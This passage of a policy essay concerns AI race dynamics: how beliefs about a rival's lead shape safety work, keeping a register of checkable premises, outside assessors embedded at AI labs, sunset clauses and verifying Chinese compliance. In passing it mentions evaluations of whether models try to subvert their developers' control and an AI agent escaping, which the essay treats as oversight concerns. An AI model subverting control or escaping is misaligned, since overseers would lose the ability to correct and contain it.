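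They argue that inspection must be likely enough to catch cheating that the inspected state complies, but must reveal so little else that the inspecting state would rather keep the agreement than attack or build more arms. Suppose compliance requires at least a 50% chance of catching a violation, but any inspection with more than a 40% chance would reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile. Then no inspection can support a deal. If the upper limit were 70%, any chance of detection between 50% and 70% would work. In their model, rivals can always reach a deal if inspection reveals nothing of military value, however tempting it is to cheat.

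Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American analysts wrongly concluded from this that Iraq was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could monitor, but not armies or air forces.

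The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, so the problem is important. But it may not explain every failure to agree, and other scholars put more weight on domestic politics.

Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict between the two requirements to be worst when a weapon resembles civilian technology or sits beside other secrets. Both conditions could apply to a data centre that trains new models and serves ordinary customers. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and states don't want to limit the valuable civilian uses.

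The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* notes that monitoring can also reveal targets. This matters for data centres because, as Fudenberg and Koh report, two other groups have outlined how threats to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. A detailed inspection report could help a rival to verify a limit on computing, but it could also help the rival to plan such an attack. Inspecting model weights might let a rival copy them, though this extends Coe and Vaynman's argument beyond the weapons cases that support it.

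### Mistaken beliefs and other omissions

Players in these models may be uncertain, but their beliefs are as accurate as their information allows. None of them trusts an inflated announcement or an outdated estimate. The example of A and B shows how much such errors can matter.

If A leads by four months but believes it leads by one, it does 1.25 months of safety work when it could have done five, and the chance of disaster is 79% instead of 17%. If A leads by one month but believes it leads by four, it plans five months of safety work. If B sees this, B can do almost four months of safety work and still win, so the chance of disaster is about 33%, compared with 79% if A had known its true lead.

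Correcting A's exaggerated fear of B therefore makes this race much safer. If A has been complacent, correcting that helps it win but makes a disaster more likely, so whether the correction is worthwhile depends on how bad B's victory would be.

The two models of one-time choices also treat safety work only as something that slows a team down, although it may make a product more useful. Neither lets a follower learn from the leader's AI models, as Chinese developers have done through distillation. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out spying, voluntary disclosure and agreements. Commercial rewards can matter as much as information. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that above a certain market size, firms race for AGI even though achieving it has negative expected value for them.

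### Who should see the estimates

None of this is a reason for a company to avoid checking its beliefs, because A's board can learn that B is further behind than the board thought without telling B anything. The models are relevant to who else should see the result, which depends on the kind of estimate.

Keeping estimates based on released models secret achieves little, since anyone with access can test those models. If an agency published only the reassuring estimates, readers would soon take its silence to mean that the race was close. It should therefore decide whether to publish an estimate before it knows the result.

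Estimates of unreleased models are best shared only with a reviewer, because publishing them could reveal a close race and collecting them could expose a developer's secrets. The reviewer can tell a board whether the evidence supports its decision without giving rivals the figures. Some information will still leak. If the reviewer announces that A no longer has a significant lead, B learns that it is close to A. A public commitment that depends on A's lead has the same drawback.

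Rivals should learn quickly whether the others have slowed down or broken an agreed limit, because restraint depends on being able to respond. This requires less detail than a full comparison of capabilities, so sharing the information should be less dangerous. Where trust is very low, rivals should aim for fast, reliable reports, because a modest improvement in speed could make them wait for each other.

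The case is stronger for publishing evidence about what the winner would gain. If leads turn out to fade quickly, losing matters less and *e* falls. A lower *e* never increases the risk in either model of one-time choices. With a one-month lead, reducing *e* from 0.8 to 0.4 lets A double its safety work to 2.5 months. With a four-month lead, the same reduction lets A do all six months of safety work.

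## How can a premise be written down so that it can be checked?

A company can keep its premises in a *premise register*, an up-to-date list that states each premise in checkable wording and gives its evidence, indicators, owner and review date. Army planners, business scholars, water managers and safety engineers have developed methods that help write one. The methods are fairly compatible, but there is little evidence on how much any of them improves decisions.

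### Finding the hidden premises

RAND developed assumption-based planning around 1990 for the US Army, which was trying to plan up to 30 years ahead by extrapolating trends just as the Soviet bloc collapsed. Dewar and his colleagues divide the method into five steps:

1. Find the important assumptions behind an existing plan.
2. Work out which of them could fail within the period that the plan covers.
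3. Choose signposts that would show an assumption becoming more or less likely to fail.
4. Choose *shaping actions*, which help to keep an assumption true, or to make it fail if failure would be welcome.
5. Choose *hedging actions*, which prepare the organisation for the failure of an assumption.

Suppose A's plan assumes that B is close behind. A would be glad if that stopped being true, so one shaping action is to block the fraudulent accounts through which B copies A's models. A hedging action is to design the extra safety tests now, so that a pause could start quickly if B fell further behind.

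The first two steps resemble the Key Assumptions Check that intelligence analysts use, but Dewar and his colleagues give more advice on where to look. They start from what a plan commits the organisation to do and ask what must be true for that to make sense. A plan's choices are more informative than its aspirations for this purpose. An army that decides to stress offensive operations is probably relying on some belief about its enemies, whereas a promise to produce excellent soldiers reveals little, because no army would promise the opposite. In one draft of Army doctrine they found 23 assumptions, eight of them unstated.

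To find out which assumptions could fail, they asked 16 experts to imagine waking after 30 years of sleep and having to work out the Army's new role. The experts could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. Each question pointed to a change that an expert thought both possible and important. Several rounds produced four threatened assumptions to study in detail. One was that the Army would keep a primary role in maintaining global stability, which would fail if the United States stopped acting as the world's policeman. Similarly, A's staff could imagine returning from six months' leave and ask ten questions about B. Asking whether B still had access to American chips would identify one way the premise could fail.

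*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) applies a related approach to AI policy. It identifies hidden premises by comparing five proposals, a California bill and others from OpenAI, civil society groups, academics and a group of US senators, on why to govern AI, what to govern, who should do it and how. For example, a proposal that gives auditors the job of examining frontier models relies on the premise that capable auditors exist and can get access.

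Four of the five proposals made that assumption about auditors, and four assumed that the government had enough technical talent. The proposals disagree on much else, so a reader who compared only their recommendations could miss that one false assumption would cause problems for several of them at once. Research on auditing has found that auditors often lack independence and that audit standards are poorly defined.

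OpenAI's October 2023 proposal gave the task of aligning superintelligence to its Superalignment team. That premise lapsed in May 2024, when the company disbanded the team.

Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison did not test whether the assumptions were true, and that leaving an assumption out of a proposal doesn't necessarily mean its writers rejected it. They also could not tell whether the writers thought an assumption already held or would hold later. An entry in a register needs a date to prevent this confusion.

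It is uncertain how well assumption-based planning works. In *Beyond ABP as a post-planning tool*, Dewar (2009) gives it the relatively narrow role of testing and improving existing plans. He and his colleagues had earlier written that nothing done in the short term could prove the value of a planning method, and suggested judging theirs by whether planners found it useful. Army planners did, but that doesn't show that their plans improved. Comparing similar plans made with and without the method would be a stronger test.

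### Checking before the results come in

Companies usually check a strategy by comparing results with targets, but this can miss a failed premise. A's training run could meet every deadline and stay within budget while B fell a year behind, because none of A's targets depends on B.

The management scholars Georg Schreyögg and Horst Steinmann proposed *premise control* in 1987 to fill this gap. According to Managing Research Library's *strategic control*, they had noticed that companies often reacted late to planning failures because they lacked information on whether the plan was still valid. Durden (2001), in *The Development of a Strategic Control Framework*, describes how they combined three kinds of checking:

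- *Premise control* begins when planners adopt a premise, before anyone acts on the plan. Somebody then keeps comparing that premise with the world.
- *Implementation control* begins when work starts, and compares results with milestones.
- *Strategic surveillance* runs throughout and is deliberately unfocused, so that it can catch threats nobody listed.

A would use premise control to track B's progress and implementation control to track the training run. Through surveillance, it might notice that a third company, C, was about to overtake both A and B.

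Someone still has to interpret new information about a premise. Julian and Scifres, in *An Interpretive Perspective on the Role of Strategic Control*, suggest that managers judge both how badly a premise has failed and how much the strategy depends on it. General Motors, for example, changed its strategy for its Saturn division when it became clear that Saturn could not achieve the costs the company had assumed. Managers can mistakenly change course on a false alarm or carry on after a real change. Julian and Scifres think the second mistake is more likely when markets move fast.

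They also warn that formal procedures can narrow what people look at. In the 1960s, IBM introduced many procedures to control the confusion around a new computer, and it later applied them to news from outside the company. It then reacted slowly to RISC, a simpler type of processor. Fixed indicators work well for tracking a premise that A has already identified, but A also needs someone free to look beyond them.

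There is little evidence that premise control improves performance, partly because few companies seem to have tried anything like it. Goold and Quinn (1990), in *The paradox of strategic controls*, reviewed evidence suggesting that few companies had any system for checking strategy. *Quality strategy, strategic control systems, and organizational performance* (1997) used survey data from car and computer companies in four countries. Durden reports that it gave only mixed support to the idea that companies do better when their controls match their strategy. *Does a Feedforward Orientation Provide Competitive Advantages Under Disruptive Conditions?* (2024) argues for checking before results come in, and offers a literature review and one illustrative case.

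Low use does not show that the idea is bad. Durden lists ordinary obstacles, such as cost, bureaucracy and staff who resist new measurements. He also reports a deeper objection from the management scholar Henry Mintzberg, who argued that the more clearly people articulate a strategy, the more deeply it becomes embedded in their habits. In the same way, people could keep citing a premise in the register long after its evidence had gone stale. An expiry date, after which nobody may rely on the entry, would partly address this problem.

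### Fixing the turning point in advance

Water managers have to decide how high to build flood defences without knowing how far the sea will rise. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) presents a way to plan for this and applies it to the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. Planners work out the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting its objectives, called its *adaptation tipping point*. They then draw the possible sequences of measures, often in the style of a metro map, and mark where they could switch from one sequence to another. The finished strategy contains the first actions, the later options and the signals for adopting those options or revisiting the decision (Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel, 2019, *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*).

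The signal has to come before the tipping point, because changing course takes time. Suppose a barrier protects a city until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres, a replacement takes ten years to build, and the sea is rising by one centimetre a year. The city must start building when the rise reaches 40 centimetres.

The same arithmetic applies to A. Suppose A would pause if B were more than three months behind, but needs two months to move staff and rearrange its computing contracts. If B falls another half a month behind every month, A should begin preparing when the gap reaches two months (3 − 2 × 0.5). But the gap can jump by months on the day of a release, whereas the sea rises gradually. A may get no warning, so it has more reason than the city to prepare the alternative in advance.

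Planners long had no agreed way to judge a set of signals before relying on it. *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* (2019) proposes four criteria: relevance, observability, completeness and parsimony. For A, relevance rules out counting B's press releases, and observability rules out relying on B's private test results. Completeness requires indicators for every important way the premise could fail, and parsimony keeps the list short enough for someone to follow.

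Planners have used adaptive pathways for flood protection in the Netherlands and New Zealand, so the method is practical enough for governments to adopt. It is much less clear whether it leads to better decisions, since many of the turning points lie decades ahead. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* concluded only that the approach was worth testing and using further. Five years later, *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt* (Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) still treated how to design the monitoring system as an open question.

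### Listing what would defeat the argument

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft, and some AI researchers want developers to write them for frontier models. In some versions, the writers also list *defeaters*, which are reasons the argument might fail, and either answer each one or record it as a remaining doubt.

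A defeater can attack the claim, the evidence or the step from one to the other. If A argues from B's high test scores that B will soon catch up, the list might include these:

- B's next model turns out to be much weaker than A expected, so the claim is probably false.
- B trained its model on the test questions, so the scores are poor evidence.
- B's scores are accurate, but B gained its recent points by copying A and can no longer do so. Past progress then doesn't support the forecast.

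People often overlook the last kind, because they check whether a number is right and forget to ask whether it supports the conclusion.

People can write a safety case without seriously looking for defeaters. The British Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case, but in September 2006 a fire destroyed one over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork. One disaster can't show that safety cases do no good, and controlled studies of their effect on accidents are scarce. But a premise register could become paperwork in the same way at a company whose executives had already made up their minds.

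### One entry in a register

The premise "B is within three months of our best model" could describe the look-back gap or forecast how soon B will catch up. The decision settles which meaning A needs. Suppose A's safety team has reduced its request from six months to three, and the executives would agree to the pause if they expected B still to be behind at the end of it. They need the forecast. An entry might read as follows, with invented figures:

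| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Wording | By 1 March 2027, B will offer customers a model that scores at least as high as the model A finished on 1 December 2026. The score is the average of three named private tests, which an outside evaluator runs with the same budget for both models. |
| Decision it supports | A starts training its next model in December and does not first spend three months on safety work. |
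| Purpose | A does not want B to take the lead during a pause. |
| Evidence | B's best model is 6 points behind and B has gained about 2.5 points a month, so it would catch up in about 2.4 months. |
| Possible defeaters | B trained on similar questions; B's gains depended on copying A; B's new chips arrive late. |
| Confidence | 80% on 1 December |
| Indicators | Two evaluators' private tests of B's next model; chip deliveries to B; B's release dates |
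| Owner | A named analyst who does not work on the training run |
| Review date | 21 January 2027, or at once if confidence falls below 50% |
| Expiry date | 1 March 2027 |

People could game this wording. B could train for a public test to impress investors, which is harder if the tests are private. A's staff could also pick tests on which B does well if they wanted to keep racing, so it helps to name the tests before the results arrive. Dewar and his colleagues advise choosing signposts that are hard to misrepresent. Chip deliveries are harder to fake than a benchmark score, although they reveal less about what B can do.

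Precise wording also invites overly literal readings. If B launches an equally good model on 3 March, the premise is false, but the executives' worry was justified. If B matches the score with a model so expensive that hardly anyone can use it, the premise is true, but B may be little threat. The purpose line is meant for such cases. A sensible rule is to use the exact wording to determine when people must look again, so that executives can't always say that B was still close in some sense. The purpose should then guide what people decide, so that executives can't win the argument on a technicality.

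Claims about intentions are harder to write down. A's case for starting now also assumes that B would keep up its pace if A paused, and no test measures that. Dewar and his colleagues had similar trouble with political assumptions. They couldn't find a single event that would clearly signal the end of the Army's global role, so they suggested collecting instances for and against that role continuing.

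Royal Dutch Shell did better by watching for particular people. In the 1980s it was considering a platform costing billions of dollars to extract gas from the North Atlantic. The plan assumed that gas prices would not fall, partly because European countries informally limited the Soviet share of their oil and gas markets to 35%. Shell's planners thought these countries might drop the limit if the Soviet Union opened up, so they listed people who might lead such a change, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. The story comes from the strategist Peter Schwartz's book on planning, and such books tend to feature successes. It still shows that a planner can turn a vague question about a government's direction into something observable.

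A could also watch whom B appoints to run its safety work, whether B signs contracts that it could cancel during a pause, and what B did when another company slowed down. These signs would justify only moderate confidence, so the entry should give a figure nearer 60% than 95%.

### Updating the entry

A's analyst begins at 80%, which means odds of 4 to 1 that the premise is true. In early December an evaluator reports that B's new model did badly on its private tests. The analyst thinks such a result had a 20% chance if B really is going to catch up by March and a 60% chance if it isn't, so the result is three times likelier if the premise is false. The rule for updating is

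new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if true ÷ chance if false).

The new odds are 4 × (0.2 ÷ 0.6) = 4/3. Odds of *o* to 1 correspond to a probability of *o*/(1 + *o*), so confidence falls to about 57%.

A few days later, a second evaluator also reports a weak result. On its own, this result had a 30% chance of occurring if the premise is true and a 60% chance if it is false. If the two results are related only through the premise, the odds that the premise is true become 4/3 × (0.3 ÷ 0.6) = 2/3, a probability of 40%. This is below the review line, so the executives have to review the decision.

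But the evaluators may have used many of the same tasks. If B is unusually weak at those tasks, a poor result on the first set makes a poor result on the second likely even if B is about to catch up. The analyst therefore has to estimate how likely the second result was *given the first*. Suppose that probability is 60% if the premise is true and 75% if it is false. The second result is then only 1.25 times as likely if the premise is false, so confidence in the premise stays just above the threshold.

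| How the second result relates to the first | How much likelier it is if the premise is false | Confidence after both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 times | 40% |
| Many of the same tasks | 1.25 times | 52% |
| The same result, reported twice | No likelier | 57% |
| Rules out B's excuse for the first | 3 times | 31% |

Dependence can also make evidence stronger, as the last row shows. B might blame the first result on a faulty setup. If the second evaluator then uses the setup B recommends and gets the same score, the second result may be more informative than it would have been alone.

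All these ratios are judgements, and small changes to them can determine whether confidence falls below 50%. After the first result, the second has to be more than 1.33 times as likely if the premise is false as if it is true to bring confidence below 50%. An analyst who wants to avoid a review could persuade herself that the right figure is 1.3. Before she sees a result, she should therefore write down what each possible result would mean. She should also record which sources share data.

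Time is also evidence. If B is equally likely to launch a matching model on any given day until it does so, an 80% chance over the 90 days to 1 March means that, with *d* days left and no launch,

chance of a launch by 1 March = 1 − 0.2^(*d*/90).

Even if no other news arrives, this figure falls to 50% around 21 January, so the entry has that review date. The calculation would be wrong if B had announced a launch for late February, because silence in January would then be very weak evidence.

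Reviews can also be too frequent. Suppose A's executives reconsider the whole decision every week, and each meeting has an independent 5% chance of changing it because of a false alarm. Over 13 weeks, the chance of at least one such change is 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%. With only two meetings in that period, it is about 10%. Stopping and restarting a training run is expensive, and staff who expect another reversal may stop taking the decisions seriously.

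Separating the estimate from the decision avoids most of this. The analyst updates the figure whenever evidence arrives, but the executives reopen the decision only on the review date or when the figure crosses the threshold. If the estimate starts at 80%, a piece of evidence would have to be more than four times as likely if the premise were false as if it were true to trigger an early review, so a single noisy test seldom would.

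On 1 March the entry expires, even if B has launched a matching model as forecast. By then A has a partly trained new model, and what B could do by March is no longer relevant. If A's executives want to keep citing B, the analyst has to write a new entry with a new date and comparison.

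## Who should check the premises, and what should follow when one fails?

A's analyst can keep a register entry up to date without affecting any decision, because the executives who want to train the next model decide how to respond to it. A good reviewer would see the evidence, understand it, have no stake in the answer and be able to make the executives reconsider. Each possible reviewer lacks at least one of these qualities.

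| Reviewer | Access and expertise | Independence | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company board or trust | Can ask for anything the company knows, but members are seldom experts in testing models | Directors have duties to the company and may own shares | Can overrule executives, if its rules allow |
| Staff | Know their own models well and rivals' models less well | Depend on the company for pay | Can object, resign or speak out |
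| Outside assessor | Often expert, but sees what the company agrees to show | Better without payment, though the company controls access | Can publish, but can't give orders |
| Government evaluator | Can test models and may receive intelligence | Independent of companies, but not of government policy | Depends on the law |
| Legislature | Can demand testimony, but has few technical experts | Open to lobbying | Can change the law or stop funding |
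| Body shared between rivals | Could compare its members' unreleased models | No single member controls it, but all may want to continue | Only what members grant |

Anthropic's board and trust already have to approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk, but they would judge it from an analysis by the company's own staff. An outside assessor could examine the evidence, and the board could then be required to respond to the findings in writing. Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let in assessors who could examine the evidence.

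### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "employee-like access", and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun working under this arrangement. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto the evaluators' conclusions. These terms are better than earlier ones. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's August Risk Report on misaligned models, the company could have blocked publication, though it removed nothing.

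METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what such access can achieve. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 members of staff and took no payment.

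The assessors could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was defensible, but readers could not have guessed from it how close Anthropic was to a doubling, which its policy uses as a threshold.

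METR was assessing Anthropic's own progress, not its lead over competitors, but the two are hard to separate. On a general index of capability, METR found that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate for Anthropic's models and 1.4 times for all developers' models combined. One explanation for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. Another is that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, in which case benchmarks would understate its lead.

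An assessor with access to several companies could do much better. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of the risk from misaligned AI agents. With the companies' consent, METR could also have given all the models the same private tasks and told each company's board whether the evidence supported its beliefs about the other three companies. This wouldn't cover Chinese developers, but the scenario in which Anthropic must delay also depends on its lead over American competitors.

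In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to carry out assessments, initially of OpenAI's own models (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo, for example, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their developers' control (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they lack the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

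Some of the terms would cause trouble if assessors began to check claims about rivals. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A company's true lead depends largely on those models. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. However, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete findings, so it could act on evidence that the public never sees.

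Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. The objection about authority is the most serious. METR's social ties have not stopped it from publicly criticising Anthropic's evidence, as it did over the February Risk Report, but nobody knows whether a company would keep inviting an assessor whose findings delayed a major product.

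Even a fully independent assessor needs a definite claim to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies seldom make structured claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify or falsify. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) therefore proposes that developers state specific safety claims for assessors to test. A premise register would likewise give assessors specific claims about rivals to test.

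### The White House and Congress

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
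2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. An auditor could therefore approve everything at a company whose main reason for hurrying no longer held. Extending the auditor's task to claims about competitors would be simple, since the board committee already exists to receive such findings.

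The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, fairly asks who audits the auditors, although her own company sells AI assurance. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Such a board could examine claims about rivals without having a product to sell, but only if its members were free to contradict the president who appointed them.

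Government evaluators may also see models early. In June Trump signed an order that lets the government vet advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. He had postponed an earlier signing because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to Newsday. Someone could write down that premise and check how much of its lead America would lose through a month of optional testing. In September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the still-confidential framework behind the order (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). Without the framework, outsiders can't tell whether evaluators compare the companies whose models they see.

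Congress is considering stronger government powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act, none of which had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and the SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside companies. These powers mainly concern the danger of a developer's own models, but a regulator with evaluators in several companies could easily check what each one claims about the others if Congress gave it that task.

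### Decisions that expire

A *sunset clause* ends a law or decision on a set date unless someone renews it. A *review clause* requires people to reconsider the law or decision by a set date, but it stays in force if they do nothing.

The American authorisation for the Iraq war shows what can happen without either. In October 2002 Congress passed a resolution that cited Iraq's supposed weapons programmes and had no expiry date. It stayed in force after investigators found no such weapons, and in January 2020 the government cited it to help justify killing an Iranian general. Congress repealed it only in December 2025.

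Sunset clauses have a mixed record. When Congress passed the Patriot Act after the September 2001 attacks, it gave 16 surveillance powers an expiry date. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and it repeatedly extended the other two with little change. The National Security Agency was secretly using one of those two to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk, which Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed in 2013. The next year a federal privacy board, whose members could read the secret files, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. When the power came up for renewal in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection.

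The expiry date gave Congress an occasion to act in 2015, but so had several earlier ones. The new evidence and a court ruling against the programme probably made the difference. Britain's Coronavirus Act shows another weakness. In September 2020 members of Parliament had 90 minutes to debate its temporary powers, could only keep or reject them as a whole, and renewed them by 330 votes to 24.

Texas has had more success with regular expiry. Since 1977, many of its agencies have faced closure about every 12 years unless the legislature renews them, and permanent staff review each agency before the legislature decides. The state has abolished about 40 agencies outright and changed the duties of many others. These examples can't show how often sunset clauses work, but they suggest that expiry dates work better when someone has gathered fresh evidence and can propose partial changes.

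A's board could approve the training run for three months at a time and require a current register entry for each renewal. A government that speeds up A's permits because a rival is close could likewise stop doing so when that premise no longer holds. The change would have to apply only to future permits, because nobody would finance a data centre if the permission to run it might be withdrawn in three months.

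A sunset clause can also end something by accident. The remaining Patriot Act powers expired in March 2020 because politicians failed to agree on how to renew them, not because they judged the powers useless. A safety rule could expire the same way while its premise still held. Legislators should consider whether it would be worse to lose a rule that is still needed or to keep one that isn't before they choose what happens on the expiry date.

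### What should happen after a failure

Suppose A's reviewer finds that B is a year behind and that A's reason for skipping the safety work has failed. The mildest response is a public notice. The minister who sped up A's permits would learn of this, but A could publish the notice and carry on as before.

Requiring a fresh written justification would demand more thought. A's executives would have 30 days either to change course or to give new reasons, each with its own premises and evidence. American courts require something close to this of federal agencies. Executives could still replace a failed reason with a new one, such as customer demand, but the board would see the change and could ask whether the new reason also justifies skipping the safety work. The weakness of this approach is that a company with good lawyers can write a justification for almost anything.

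A could also slow down while it decides, for example by continuing its current training run but starting no new one and ordering no more chips. This would keep the decision open at a modest cost and give the executives a reason to finish the review quickly.

An automatic stop would reassure outsiders most, because it leaves the executives no discretion. It would also put the executives under the most pressure to deny that the premise had failed, as Karnofsky's experience at Anthropic suggests.

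A simple calculation shows how the size of the consequence affects honesty. Suppose admitting the failure costs A the equivalent of *C* months of progress. If A hides it, a reviewer will discover this with probability *q*, and A will then bear the same cost plus a penalty *P*. Admitting the failure is cheaper if

*C* < *q*(*C* + *P*), which simplifies to *P* > *C*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

| Consequence of admitting failure | Chance of discovery | Penalty needed for honesty |
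|---|---|---|
| Two weeks of work on a new justification | 30% | More than 1.2 months |
| Six-month stop | 30% | More than 14 months |
| Six-month stop | 80% | More than 1.5 months |

Executives may be honest for other reasons, but the calculation suggests that a severe consequence needs a reviewer who is very likely to notice when a premise fails. An automatic stop makes little sense for a premise that only A's own staff can judge.

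A sensible compromise is to require the written justification whenever a premise fails, and to stop new work automatically if the executives miss the deadline. A missed deadline is easier to verify than whether B is "close", which people can argue about for months. The board should also say that a failed premise is not necessarily anybody's mistake. An analyst who was 80% confident in a claim that turned out false may have judged the evidence well, and punishing her would teach other analysts to delay reporting failed premises.

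### Checking a rival in another country

To check claims about China, American reviewers need information from their own government or from the Chinese side, because METR cannot simply ask Moonshot or DeepSeek for an office. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

The two countries could use the dialogue to agree on what terms such as "large training run" and "pause" mean. The incident channel could help establish whether an AI agent's escape was an accident or an attack. Both sides could also compare what they heard through the channel with what they learned elsewhere. If China repeatedly reported incidents that American agencies later confirmed, its other reports would deserve more trust. But neither arrangement could prove that China's leaders don't want superintelligence, because a government that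 did want it would have strong reason to deny it.

A communication channel also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, lists ten ways to verify an agreement without relying on trust. A country can use some of them without the other side's consent, such as satellite images, measurements of energy use, and customs and financial records. Others need consent, including chips that report on their own use and inspections of data centres.

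Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes one such system in detail. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training, developers would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would check that the fingerprints matched the records. Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If a secret run used 5% of the chips in a data centre, a random sample of 59 would include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%. Sampling would not detect chips that a country had hidden elsewhere, so Shavit also wants inspectors to track chips from the factory.

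These methods could show whether China had kept to an agreed limit on large training runs. They would be much worse at detecting a better algorithm or a small experiment, and they could not reveal what a government planned to do after the agreement ended. Neither side would willingly share model weights, training methods, details of its security or the names of its spies. Inspections would also have to avoid exposing data centres to attack.

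The premise that China would not match American restraint is easier to check than the premise that it seeks superintelligence. Inspectors could observe whether Chinese developers kept to a short joint delay, but this would not show what they would do if America paused alone.

### Secret evidence and useful rivals' news

Outside reviewers with security clearances can check a premise even when the best evidence for it is secret. Some evidence must stay secret, because publishing an intercepted message could show China how to prevent the next interception. But the privacy board that examined the telephone programme read classified files and still published a clear conclusion. A similar board could report whether secret evidence supported an official's claim that China was six months behind, and how confident the board was, without describing the sources. The intelligence errors about Iraq's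 weapons are a good reason to want such a review.

The privacy board's later history shows the limits of this answer. In January 2025 Trump removed three of its members, leaving it too few to take official action. A reviewer of secret premises would need protection from dismissal, and probably a duty to report to Congress as well as to the president.

Another objection is that announcing a lapse would help the rival. Anthropic gave a related reason for redacting most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". There is some historical support for this objection. When the Kennedy administration announced in 1961 that the missile gap did not exist, it also revealed that the Soviet Union was behind. Some historians think exposing this weakness helped persuade the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to put missiles in Cuba the following year.

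The danger is small for findings about released models, because rivals can test those models themselves. B could gain much more from learning that A has an unreleased model far ahead of everyone else's, or that A is about to slow down.

Reviewers can handle such cases by informing decision-makers first and the public later. A's board and any official who relied on the premise should hear of the failure at once. The public could receive the finding after a fixed delay, perhaps three months. The public version would omit technical details and state how much the conclusion depends on them. METR already has the right to make such statements about Anthropic's redactions. The delay should be the same whether the finding helps or embarrasses the company.
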